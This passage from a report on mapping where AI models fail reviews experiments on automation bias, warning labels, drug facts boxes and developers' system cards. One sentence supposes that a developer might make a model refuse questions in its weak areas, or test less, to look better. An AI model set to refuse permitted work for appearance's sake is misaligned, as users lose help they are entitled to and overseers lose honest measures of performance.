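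None of these experiments reports both how many of a region's queries people recognised and how many other queries they flagged by mistake. In the studies of reviews, birds and incomes, software attached the notes, so people didn't have to recognise which queries belonged to a region. Stringham and colleagues came closest, but their measure combines matching a question to the right description with judging whether the AI fails on that question, and a person can get the first right and the second wrong.

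### What to count as success

The exam-question lessons seem to have helped people predict the AI's failures, but not answer more accurately. Stringham and colleagues prefer to measure prediction because accuracy also depends on what people can do without the AI. Someone may know that the AI is probably wrong about a statistics question and still use its answer because her own guess would be worse, so her accuracy wouldn't show what she had learned.

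But knowing that the AI is likely to fail does not guarantee that people make better decisions. In the hotel review experiment, people read notes stating that the AI was right only 20% or 40% of the time on some reviews, so they would presumably have predicted its failures well. Yet their answers on those reviews were no better. A deployer that tested only people's predictions would have judged the warning a success, so it would need to measure the accuracy of their answers too.

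An overall score can rise even when people override bad advice less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and counted how often people followed good advice or overrode bad advice. They did so on 66.9% of trials with the fullest presentation, up from 61.8% with the simplest. Yet the share of bad advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The total rose because the AI was right on 75% of trials and the share of good advice people followed increased from 67.8% to 77.4%.

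The same change in behaviour would be harmful inside a failure region. If the AI were right on only 40% of cases there, the overall score would fall from 53.4% to 52.2%. Averaging over all cases in an experiment on failure maps could therefore hide that people had become worse at catching errors where errors are common.

Trust ratings are the least informative. Cabrera and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again, and found no significant difference between people who had and had not seen the notes. Behzad and colleagues asked whether the AI knew its own limitations. People who had been shown 40 times how accurate it was on similar cases did not agree significantly more than people who had seen only its answers, even though they had followed its advice differently.

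This could somewhat reassure a company that fears admitting weaknesses will drive customers away. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that produced diagrams, with errors deliberately introduced into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. So including easy tasks in a list of weak spots might not do extra damage to a product's reputation. However, these people saw the errors for themselves, and reading about errors in advance could have a different effect.

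### What the experiments leave untested

None of the experiments that gave people region-specific information tested doctors, lawyers or other professionals doing their own work. Cabrera and colleagues expect that experts might notice more of an AI's failures without help, which would make a warning less useful. But experts can also fall back on better judgment of their own, so the information could help them more.

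Participants did short tasks in which they chose between a few options, usually had no way to look anything up, and gave between 15 and 40 answers in one session. By contrast, a lawyer who asks an AI about recent rulings receives several paragraphs and has to notice what is missing. She can also search another database or ask a colleague. The button in the game with Marvin was the closest thing to a referral in any of these studies, and it was always right.

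The AI systems were old or artificial. One was a mock-up, one was a standard statistical model trained on census data, and the only language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, got 73% of its exam questions right. Most of the experiments therefore tested warnings about kinds of cases where the AI was usually wrong. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that warnings from a map of a current model would, by contrast, often be about answers that are usually right. Such warnings are harder to act on, and people may soon learn to ignore them.

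Weak spots were also far more common than they are likely to be in practice. A third of the items in the experiment with notes came from weak groups. If only 2% of a hospital's queries fall in a failure region, a doctor who asks ten questions a day will ask one of those questions about once a week, and by then she may have forgotten what she was taught. None of the studies tested people again after a week or a month. Nor did any study change the model after training people, to see whether they kept avoiding a region where it no longer failed.

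Realistic benefits may be too small for experiments of this size to detect. In the main example of the decision model, a perfect map raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The traffic-light experiment, with about 50 people per group, could reliably detect only gains above roughly five points. It would have needed about 230 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gain, and more if participants recognised the regions imperfectly.

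These experiments tested onboarding and case-level warnings, and in both the researchers made sure that people saw the information. None of the experiments directly supports the cheapest form of disclosure, a page that people can consult if they choose to, or a notice to an institution that then changes its procedures.

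## Automation bias studies in cockpits, control rooms and clinics

Aviation psychologists first described automation bias, and later researchers found it in hospitals too. Many participants in these studies were pilots, radiologists or other doctors, so the studies fill part of the gap left by the experiments with online workers. People who know that a system makes mistakes still tend to follow it when it is wrong, which is discouraging for general disclaimers. Telling them *when* it is likely to be wrong seems to change their behaviour more, but only a few studies, most of them small, have tested this, and the change is not always an improvement.

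### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor cancels a safe drug because the prescribing software flags it as dangerous. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination that the software failed to flag. Williams applied the same terms to an AI's output, but here they describe what the user does. The lawyer in Philadelphia would make an error of omission if she filed her motion without the March ruling.

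Too much trust in the system is one cause of automation bias, and limited attention is another. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with simulated military planning software, draws on theories that people look for information where they expect it to be most valuable. By that reasoning, someone with several tasks to do will rarely check a system that is nearly always right, even if she knows it sometimes fails.

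Most human-factors researchers expect automation bias only when people have several tasks at once, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). Some experiments have found it in single tasks too, perhaps because it depends on how hard the system's output is to check. Some people also follow wrong advice even after opening all the information they need to refute it, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing", and a reminder to check would do little for them.

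### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The best-known clinical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, whose results Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews along with other studies of AI and doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product, though the researchers had in fact simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

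| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. It helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of those ratings wrong. They could have checked the suggestions against the mammogram, which they had in front of them the whole time.

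The effects would probably be smaller in real clinics. Sánchez warns that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's health depended on the readings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study did not measure how well they would have done alone. Part of the difference between the columns may be help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

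In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez also cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Labeling an answer only as AI-generated may therefore do little to make people more cautious.

A missing prompt can mislead people too. Taib and colleagues asked ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service to interpret 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But it suggests that people treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong, which supports the decision model's assumption that users of a map check less outside its regions.

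### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Doctors might resist wrong advice better if they are first taught how AI fails. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

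The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

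Only three of the second group's six cases contained an error, so if the other three were unaffected, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT's advice, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

Every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so the trial does not show that it was useless. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But these doctors were still open to bad advice after 20 hours of instruction, which is far more than most chatbot users will ever get.

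### Telling operators when a system is unreliable

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, describes an early example of a failure region in air traffic control. In a simulation, controllers looked for aircraft on conflicting courses using software that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Masalonis suggested that when reliability varies predictably like this, training might correct misplaced trust. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, also studied reliability that varies with context, examining whether operators detect failures and how they scan their displays. Scanning data can show whether people moved their attention to the risky situations or only became more doubtful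 in general.

Other researchers have shown operators the conditions that affect a system's reliability. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 people reassigned surveillance craft to new routes in a simulation. They worked by hand, with advice that was right 80% of the time, or with that advice plus a display of those conditions. They covered the area better with correct advice than by hand. Imperfect advice hurt performance, but the display made up some of the loss.

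Such a display leaves the operator to work out what the conditions mean for the advice. It can therefore help in situations nobody has tested, but only if she understands the system well enough. A legal research tool could similarly list the courts whose rulings it had searched and the date of the latest ruling. The lawyer in Philadelphia would see that it had searched hardly any local rulings.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots decided how to respond to ice forming in flight, with advice from an automated system. Pilots who saw a graph of the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Similarly, a user who never relies on a model where it is likely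 to fail also rejects its correct answers there.

The 2024 experiment found no overall benefit from showing users how confident the system was. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the system's confidence was rated "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the rating was "somewhat", they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and took longer to decide. All the students became more accurate when the display showed how the system had reached its recommendation and what it had taken into account. A warning may make people less willing to agree without helping them tell good advice from bad, so a failure map would probably be more useful if each entry explained what to check.

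The most encouraging result comes from a trial with doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial much like the one in Pakistan, with 72 AI-trained physicians, ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

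The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The trial also tested the traffic light on unusually easy errors. The light combined the ratings of three language models from different families, and other models should find it fairly easy to spot an error that researchers have inserted into ChatGPT's answer. Real errors are harder to spot because models often fail on the same cases, as the overlap in *LiveMedBench* suggests. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, they would give the wrong answer a green light. A map based on experts' grading could cover some of those shared mistakes.

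### When the reliability figure is false

A deployer might publish a wrong or outdated reliability figure. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* tested how such a figure could affect users. Participants did two tasks at once with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some of them that it was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. At first, participants expected the reliability they had been told. Those told 90% had a realistic view after the first day. Those told 60% underestimated the system throughout, for two days in one experiment and four in the other. Yet the three groups used it in much the same way.

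People can therefore change their beliefs about a system without changing what they do. That may have been sensible here, because someone who would be right less than 60% of the time working alone should follow the system whichever figure she believes. She also can't use an overall figure to pick out the advice to reject. Figures attached to individual answers had a much stronger effect in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues.

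The lasting pessimism also suggests that telling users a weak region has been fixed may not be enough. Those who read the old warning may still think poorly of the model there, even after seeing it do well.

### General warnings, practice and checking

Lyell and colleagues gave people a general warning and an easy way to act on it. In their experiment, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for them. The researchers told the students that the software's alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with a drug reference built into the screen. They did not say what kinds of error the software looked for.

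The software worked correctly in some scenarios, but in others it missed the dangerous drug and raised an alert about a safe one. The students also did some scenarios with no alerts.

| Students' mistake (share of scenarios) | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students knew that the alerts could be wrong and could look up the right answer with one click, but most still followed them. Interruptions and longer case histories made no clear difference, so mental overload is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study's design may exaggerate the first kind of mistake, because each case contained one real error and a student who had just dealt with a false alert may have thought she had found it. Every group was also told that the alerts could be wrong,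 so the study can't rule out that this warning helped a little.

The software could still be worth having. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, students made about 57 per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones. The alerts would therefore reduce mistakes overall as long as they were wrong in fewer than about a third of scenarios. A hospital with a failure map could do the same calculation for each group of drugs. For groups where the software was wrong more than about a third of the time, switching it off would protect patients better than reminding users again to double-check.

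Experiencing failures in training works better than hearing about them, but the benefit can be limited to the kind of failure experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a complex simulated process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some people experienced missed alarms, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no less complacent about the system's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often. This is a reason for onboarding to cover every important kind of failure, which for a legal tool would include both invented cases and relevant cases the tool missed.

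Everyday work may not provide this practice. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because, Sánchez explains, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a population. Whoever holds the combined records can measure that performance and tell them how often the model fails.

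Some measures against automation bias don't require knowing where a model is likely to fail. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Software could withhold the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. That takes time on every case, but a hospital that knew where the model was likely to fail could require it only for those cases.

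### Why specific information might work better

A specific warning helps users direct their limited attention better than a general one does. In the main example of the decision model, the AI made 95 errors in 1,000 answers, 50 of them among the 100 answers in its failure region. A user with time to check 100 answers would come across all 50 of those errors if she checked that region, compared with about 10 errors if she followed a general warning and chose answers at random.

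A map of where a model fails can also state a pattern outright, which explanations of single answers do not. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when an AI model was systematically biased. Explaining the model's predictions raised accuracy to only 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. A map entry would identify the patients for whom the model goes wrong.

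A warning that the AI may fail helps only if the user has something better to fall back on, and relying on AI may weaken the skill she needs. In a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, the share of unassisted colonoscopies that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study compared three months before with three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a warning to work without the AI will become less useful the longer people have used it.

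### From simulators to open-ended chat

The trial in Pakistan used ChatGPT, so automation bias almost certainly extends to language models. It is much less clear whether situation-specific warnings work as well in chat.

Simulators make risky situations easy to recognise. For example, an air traffic controller can compare an aircraft's course with its flight plan. But a chatbot user has to decide whether her question counts as, say, treatment planning, and people in the study by Stringham and colleagues seem to have often applied such descriptions to the wrong questions.

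Checking is also harder in chat. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis that a chatbot has argued for takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors find cancers and adenomas but has not clearly helped them reason. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors left a lot of good advice unused. A warning that made them more suspicious of all the model's advice could have lowered their scores, and they might have gained more from knowing where the model was strong.

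The systems in the simulators also failed often. They were typically right 75% or 80% of the time, so operators could probably keep a warning in mind more easily than users of a current chatbot could. Operators had an assigned task and instructions for doing it, while a parent who asks a chatbot about a drug dose has neither and may never have thought of checking the answer as part of the task.

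## Experiments on warnings and labels

A parent asking a chatbot about a drug dose is much like someone reading the label on a medicine bottle. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested warnings on everyday products for more than half a century. On average, these warnings change behavior modestly. They work better when they give specific facts and an easy alternative, and people stop reading them when warnings appear too often.

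### From noticing to acting

*Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the steps a warning depends on: people have to come across it, notice it, understand it, believe it, remember it and act on it. A help page about failure regions could fail at the first step, because many users will never open it.

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles to estimate how strongly labels affect each step. The figures are correlations, where 0 means no effect:

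| Step | Labels telling people to cut down or stop | Labels telling people how to use a product safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

To see what the last row means, suppose that half of all people see a label and that half of all people comply. A correlation of 0.18 would then mean that 59% of those who see a label comply, compared with 41% of those who don't see one. A correlation of 0.39 would mean about 70% and 30%.

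The two columns correspond to two kinds of map entry, instructions to stop ("Do not use this chatbot for children's doses") and instructions for safe use ("Check children's doses against the leaflet"). Labels of the second kind had about twice the effect on behaviour, which is a reason to prefer entries of that kind. But the two kinds of label appear on different products, and part of the gap may be because smoking and drinking are hard to give up.

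Labels also had a larger effect (0.49) after a wider campaign had introduced them. This suggests combining onboarding with case-level warnings, although Mozannar and colleagues found no extra benefit from doing so.

The last step, complying with the warning, depends on how much trouble it is. In an experiment by Wogalter and colleagues, a sign warning that a door was broken had almost no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. In a laboratory task, people were also less likely to put on a mask and gloves when that took more effort. Andrews cites a meta-analysis that found the opposite, that people comply more when complying is more trouble. One possible reason is that products with burdensome precautions tend to be more dangerous. The two experiments are better evidence about effort because they varied it while the danger stayed the same.

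### The drug facts box

The strongest evidence in favour of disclosure comes from American drug advertising. The advertisements list side effects at length but rarely include figures on how well the drug works. Only 13% of those in a sample of popular magazines did. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page alternative, a table of what happened to people who took the drug and people who did not. The box for Abilify, as an add-on treatment for depression, shows that an extra 11% of patients improved substantially and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness.

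In a randomised trial, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. The advertisements came with a facts box for 109 of them and the standard small print for the other 122. Of the people who saw the box, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that 70% of people with the box recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of those without it. In a second trial, which used a drug that prevents heart attacks, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much the drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

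A short explanation beside the figures can help too. In a later trial with 2,944 people, 53% of those who read a brief note on the safety of new drugs chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% of those who had no note.

Schwartz and Woloshin invented the box and declare a financial interest in a company they founded, so an independent test is useful. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 British adults the same facts about a treatment either as a table or as prose. Those who saw the table understood the facts better, by 0.39 standard deviations, and still remembered slightly more six weeks later. But the format made no difference to which treatment they would recommend. Neither treatment was clearly the right choice, so there was little reason for decisions to change. Still, the result suggests that people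 in the heartburn trial chose better mainly because the box contained figures that the small print left out, and less because of the table format.

The box also gives people both sides of the comparison when they have to choose. A failure map that lists only the model's error rates would leave out one side. A parent who reads that a chatbot gets 30% of children's doses wrong also needs to know how often a pharmacist gets them wrong. However, people in these trials had agreed to read the material and answer questions about it, so the trials did not test whether anyone would notice a box in ordinary life.

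### Alerts that doctors click away

For years, hospital software has warned doctors about individual prescriptions, much as a case-level warning would. Most of these alerts don't change the prescription. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that the software at one large teaching hospital produced 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and that prescribers overrode 88% of them.

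The doctors were usually right to override the alerts. When the hospital's pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two blood thinners caused half of the alerts. Across the 23 studies, reviewers judged anywhere from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore indicate bad alerts as much as careless doctors.

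Doctors may also stop reading useful alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described reading an alert the first time and later dismissing it when they recognised it. Some stopped doing this only after making an error or changing jobs. Nurses who monitor patients' vital signs have a similar problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of vital-sign alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. On some wards, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

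Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of this fatigue. Doctors may have too much to process, or they may have grown used to seeing the same alert. A hospital should cut the total number of alerts if the problem is overload, but start with the ones that repeat most if it is habituation.

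Warnings from a failure map could easily have the same problem. In the decision model's main example, where software matches queries to regions imperfectly, more than three quarters of the answers with a warning would be correct. Even with perfect matching, four out of five warnings about GPT-5.4's weak regions on college-level exams would appear above correct answers. A doctor who checks a few answers with warnings and finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking.

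Correct alerts still prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, but the students worked through only nine patients, which is hardly enough for alert fatigue to set in.

### Warnings that spread to safe choices

People can also overreact to a warning. In a 2001 advisory about mercury, the FDA told women of childbearing age to avoid certain fish, particularly shark, swordfish, king mackerel and tilefish, but noted that seafood in general was an important part of their diet. This may be the closest historical parallel to a failure map, because it identified a few risky kinds of a food that was mostly good for people.

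Shimshack and Ward later examined shop records and found that the households at risk had cut back on all seafood. *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) reports an estimated health loss worth about $30 per household. Had these households switched to fish with less mercury, they would have gained about $587 each. In 2017 the government issued a new advisory with a chart showing which fish to eat, which to avoid and how much of each is safe. A map that lists only a model's weak regions could lead users to cut back on all use of the model, as the first advisory did with seafood, so it would be sensible to list the strong regions too.

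Boxed warnings, which the FDA requires on drugs with potentially serious risks, raise a similar concern. In 2004 the FDA ordered one for antidepressants because of suicidal thoughts in young patients. Prescriptions to young people then fell, and researchers still disagree about how much harm came from untreated depression. A boxed warning applies to the whole drug, so the doctor must decide which patients should take it anyway.

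Robinson and colleagues propose a way to weigh a warning's benefits against its harms. They count the benefit to people who stop using a product that would have left them worse off. From this they subtract the harm to people who stop when they should have continued, and the worry caused to those who do continue. They especially criticize warnings that don't distinguish large dangers from small ones, which they compare to shouting "wolf or puppy". California's Proposition 65 requires a warning on products that raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by more than one in 100,000. Smoking is over 10,000 times as risky. Yet when researchers showed people the Proposition 65 warning on a breakfast cereal, 69% judged the danger equal to that conveyed by the 1966 warning on cigarette packets.

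A failure map could cause the same confusion if it used one label for every region. An error ratio of 0.25 and one of 1.5 call for different amounts of care, and users can tell them apart only if the map includes these figures.

Labels can also work by changing what producers do, even if users behave as before. From 2006, American food labels had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. The FDA had assumed that consumers would reduce their intake by only 0.1%. But manufacturers changed their recipes, and the FDA estimated that consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012. Robinson and colleagues caution that lawsuits, local bans and publicity contributed, so the label's share of the decline is unknown. A public failure map might similarly push a developer to fix its model's weak areas to avoid looking worse than competitors. But the developer might also be tempted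 to make the model refuse questions in those areas, or to test less.

### What people infer from a missing label

Social media companies that label some false posts leave many others unlabelled. Martel (2024) reviewed research on these warnings and found that they generally reduce belief in the posts that carry them. But Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that they can also make people believe posts without warnings more, which is called the implied truth effect. People seem to assume that a post without a warning has passed a fact check.

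Some later experiments have found that warnings about misinformation also make people more suspicious of accurate news. If that carried over to AI, warning users that a model is likely to fail in one area would make them distrust its good answers in others, much as the mercury advisory put people off safe fish.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,354 people judged news posts with pictures, some of which were labelled as AI-generated. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated pictures. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with ordinary, unlabelled photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled pictures. Participants treated a label about a picture's origin as a judgment on whether the claim was true.

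A fact-checker's label means that somebody has judged a particular claim to be false, whereas a failure map labels a whole region where answers are wrong more often. Any particular answer there may well be right. Users who read the label as a verdict on that answer would discard correct answers, as people did with true claims in the experiment.

However, some extra trust in unlabelled answers is justified, because the model is more accurate outside its failure regions. The implied truth effect does harm only when users trust those answers more than their accuracy justifies, or skip worthwhile checks.

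The comparison with news holds best for topics that nobody has tested. A user may assume that the model does well on a topic with no warning, when the developer has never measured it. Proposition 65 has this problem too. California exempts natural carcinogens in food, such as a toxin found in peanuts, so a product without a warning can be more dangerous than one with a warning. A map could avoid this by showing which topics are untested.

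### "Made by AI" and "may be wrong here"

Most large experiments on AI labels have tested notices that a machine wrote something. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had a random sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about a universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but supported it just as much.

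In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect. They showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of those given the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly either. The word "expert" may explain why this label did not lower accuracy ratings while the British one did.

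Both teams preregistered their experiments and used large samples, so the small effects they found are fairly credible for mid-2024, when they ran the experiments. People have become much more familiar with AI since then. The results are also weak evidence about failure maps. Someone using a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and neither the label nor a general disclaimer helps her tell a risky answer from a safe one.

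The experiments that gave people information about individual answers come closest to testing a "may be wrong here" warning. The accuracy figures tested by Behzad and colleagues and the traffic lights for doctors had some benefit, while the notes on fake hotel reviews made no clear difference to the reviews they warned about. These results are more promising than those for "made by AI" labels, but none of the three experiments compared a region-specific warning with a general disclaimer. That comparison would be simple to run in a real chatbot, and it would show deployers whether making a map is worth the extra work.

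### Wording a warning for a failure region

Specific wording seems to help. Andrews reports that people understand specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor." UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 22,549 participants. Warnings about harm to health had more effect than warnings about addiction on most measures, including intentions to quit. Specific warnings should still be short, because people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. The details of a map belong in a table, and the warning above an answer could be as brief as "Often wrong on children's doses. Ask a pharmacist first."

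Timing matters because people forget, and because a warning can get separated from what it describes. Andrews lists closeness to the risk among the factors that make warnings more effective. Noar, who worked on the e-cigarette analysis, points out that people who share a vape at a party may never see the packet with the warning on it. Similarly, a colleague who receives a chatbot's answer by email won't see a notice shown beside it on the original screen. A warning in the text of the answer would be more likely to reach them.

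It is harder to determine how rare a warning needs to be. In the British and American experiments on "made by AI" labels, each person saw at most one label, so the results can't show how people would respond to their hundredth. The hospital studies do cover repeated exposure, and they suggest that deployers should record how often users act on each warning and how often the answer was in fact wrong. A deployer could then drop or narrow the warnings that perform worst. At the teaching hospital, fixing the alert for one drug combination could have removed up to half of all alerts.

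A warning should also direct people to something better that is close at hand, like the second door in Wogalter's experiment. For the parent with a question about a dose, a facts box for a chatbot might look like this (the figures are made up):

| Question | Chatbot wrong | Pharmacist wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for adults | 4 in 100 | 2 in 100 | Compare the answer with the leaflet |
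| Doses for children | 30 in 100 | 3 in 100 | Ask a pharmacist before giving the medicine |
| Doses for newborns | Not tested | 3 in 100 | Ask a pharmacist before giving the medicine |

The last column would work better with a button that calls a pharmacist who is available at that hour. A parent with a feverish child at two in the morning can't use a warning that only says to ask a pharmacist whose shop is closed until nine.

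## Document audits: what developers and deployers tell users now

Developers publish long reports about their models, and some give figures for particular weaknesses, mostly dangerous or disobedient behaviour. Recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI give overall scores for languages, medicine and law, but these don't help a doctor or parent tell a risky question from a safe one. Disclaimers in medical answers have become rare, although models still very often advise people to see a doctor.

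### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 and asked developers to report results by subgroup, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people. A failure map extends the same idea to topics, languages and types of cases.

Today's system cards cover much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The card reports tests in seven areas, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's own welfare. Only the seventh, capabilities, is mainly about how well the model does people's work. Healthcare takes up about two of that section's 40 pages.

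The card still serves some of the original purpose, since it has a section on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes that Chen and colleagues also used. But most of the document is about whether the model is safe to release, while a pharmacist wants to know whether to trust it on a child's dose.

### Averages for languages, law and health

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's. Both companies tested their models across many subjects or kinds of task, then mostly reported one score for each test:

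| Card | Test | What it covers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General knowledge | 42 languages | 94.0% correct on average |
| Anthropic | Facts from memory | 41 topics | Share right minus share wrong: 0.57 |
| Anthropic | Legal work | 24 practice areas | 19% of tasks fully correct |
| Anthropic | Clinicians' requests | Consultations, paperwork and research | 62.1%, adjusted for length |
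| OpenAI | Clinicians' requests | The same test | 64.7%, adjusted for length |
| OpenAI | Factual errors | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Error rates by model |

Anthropic mentions that "output quality varies by language", but the card's section on languages doesn't give a score for each one. An average of 94% can include much lower scores in some languages. If 37 of the 42 languages scored 96%, the other five could average 79%, with about five times as many errors. Claude Sonnet 5 averages 89.0% on the same test, but it scored 18 points lower in Zulu than in English on the medical exam questions in *HealMed*, a gap readers couldn't predict from that average.

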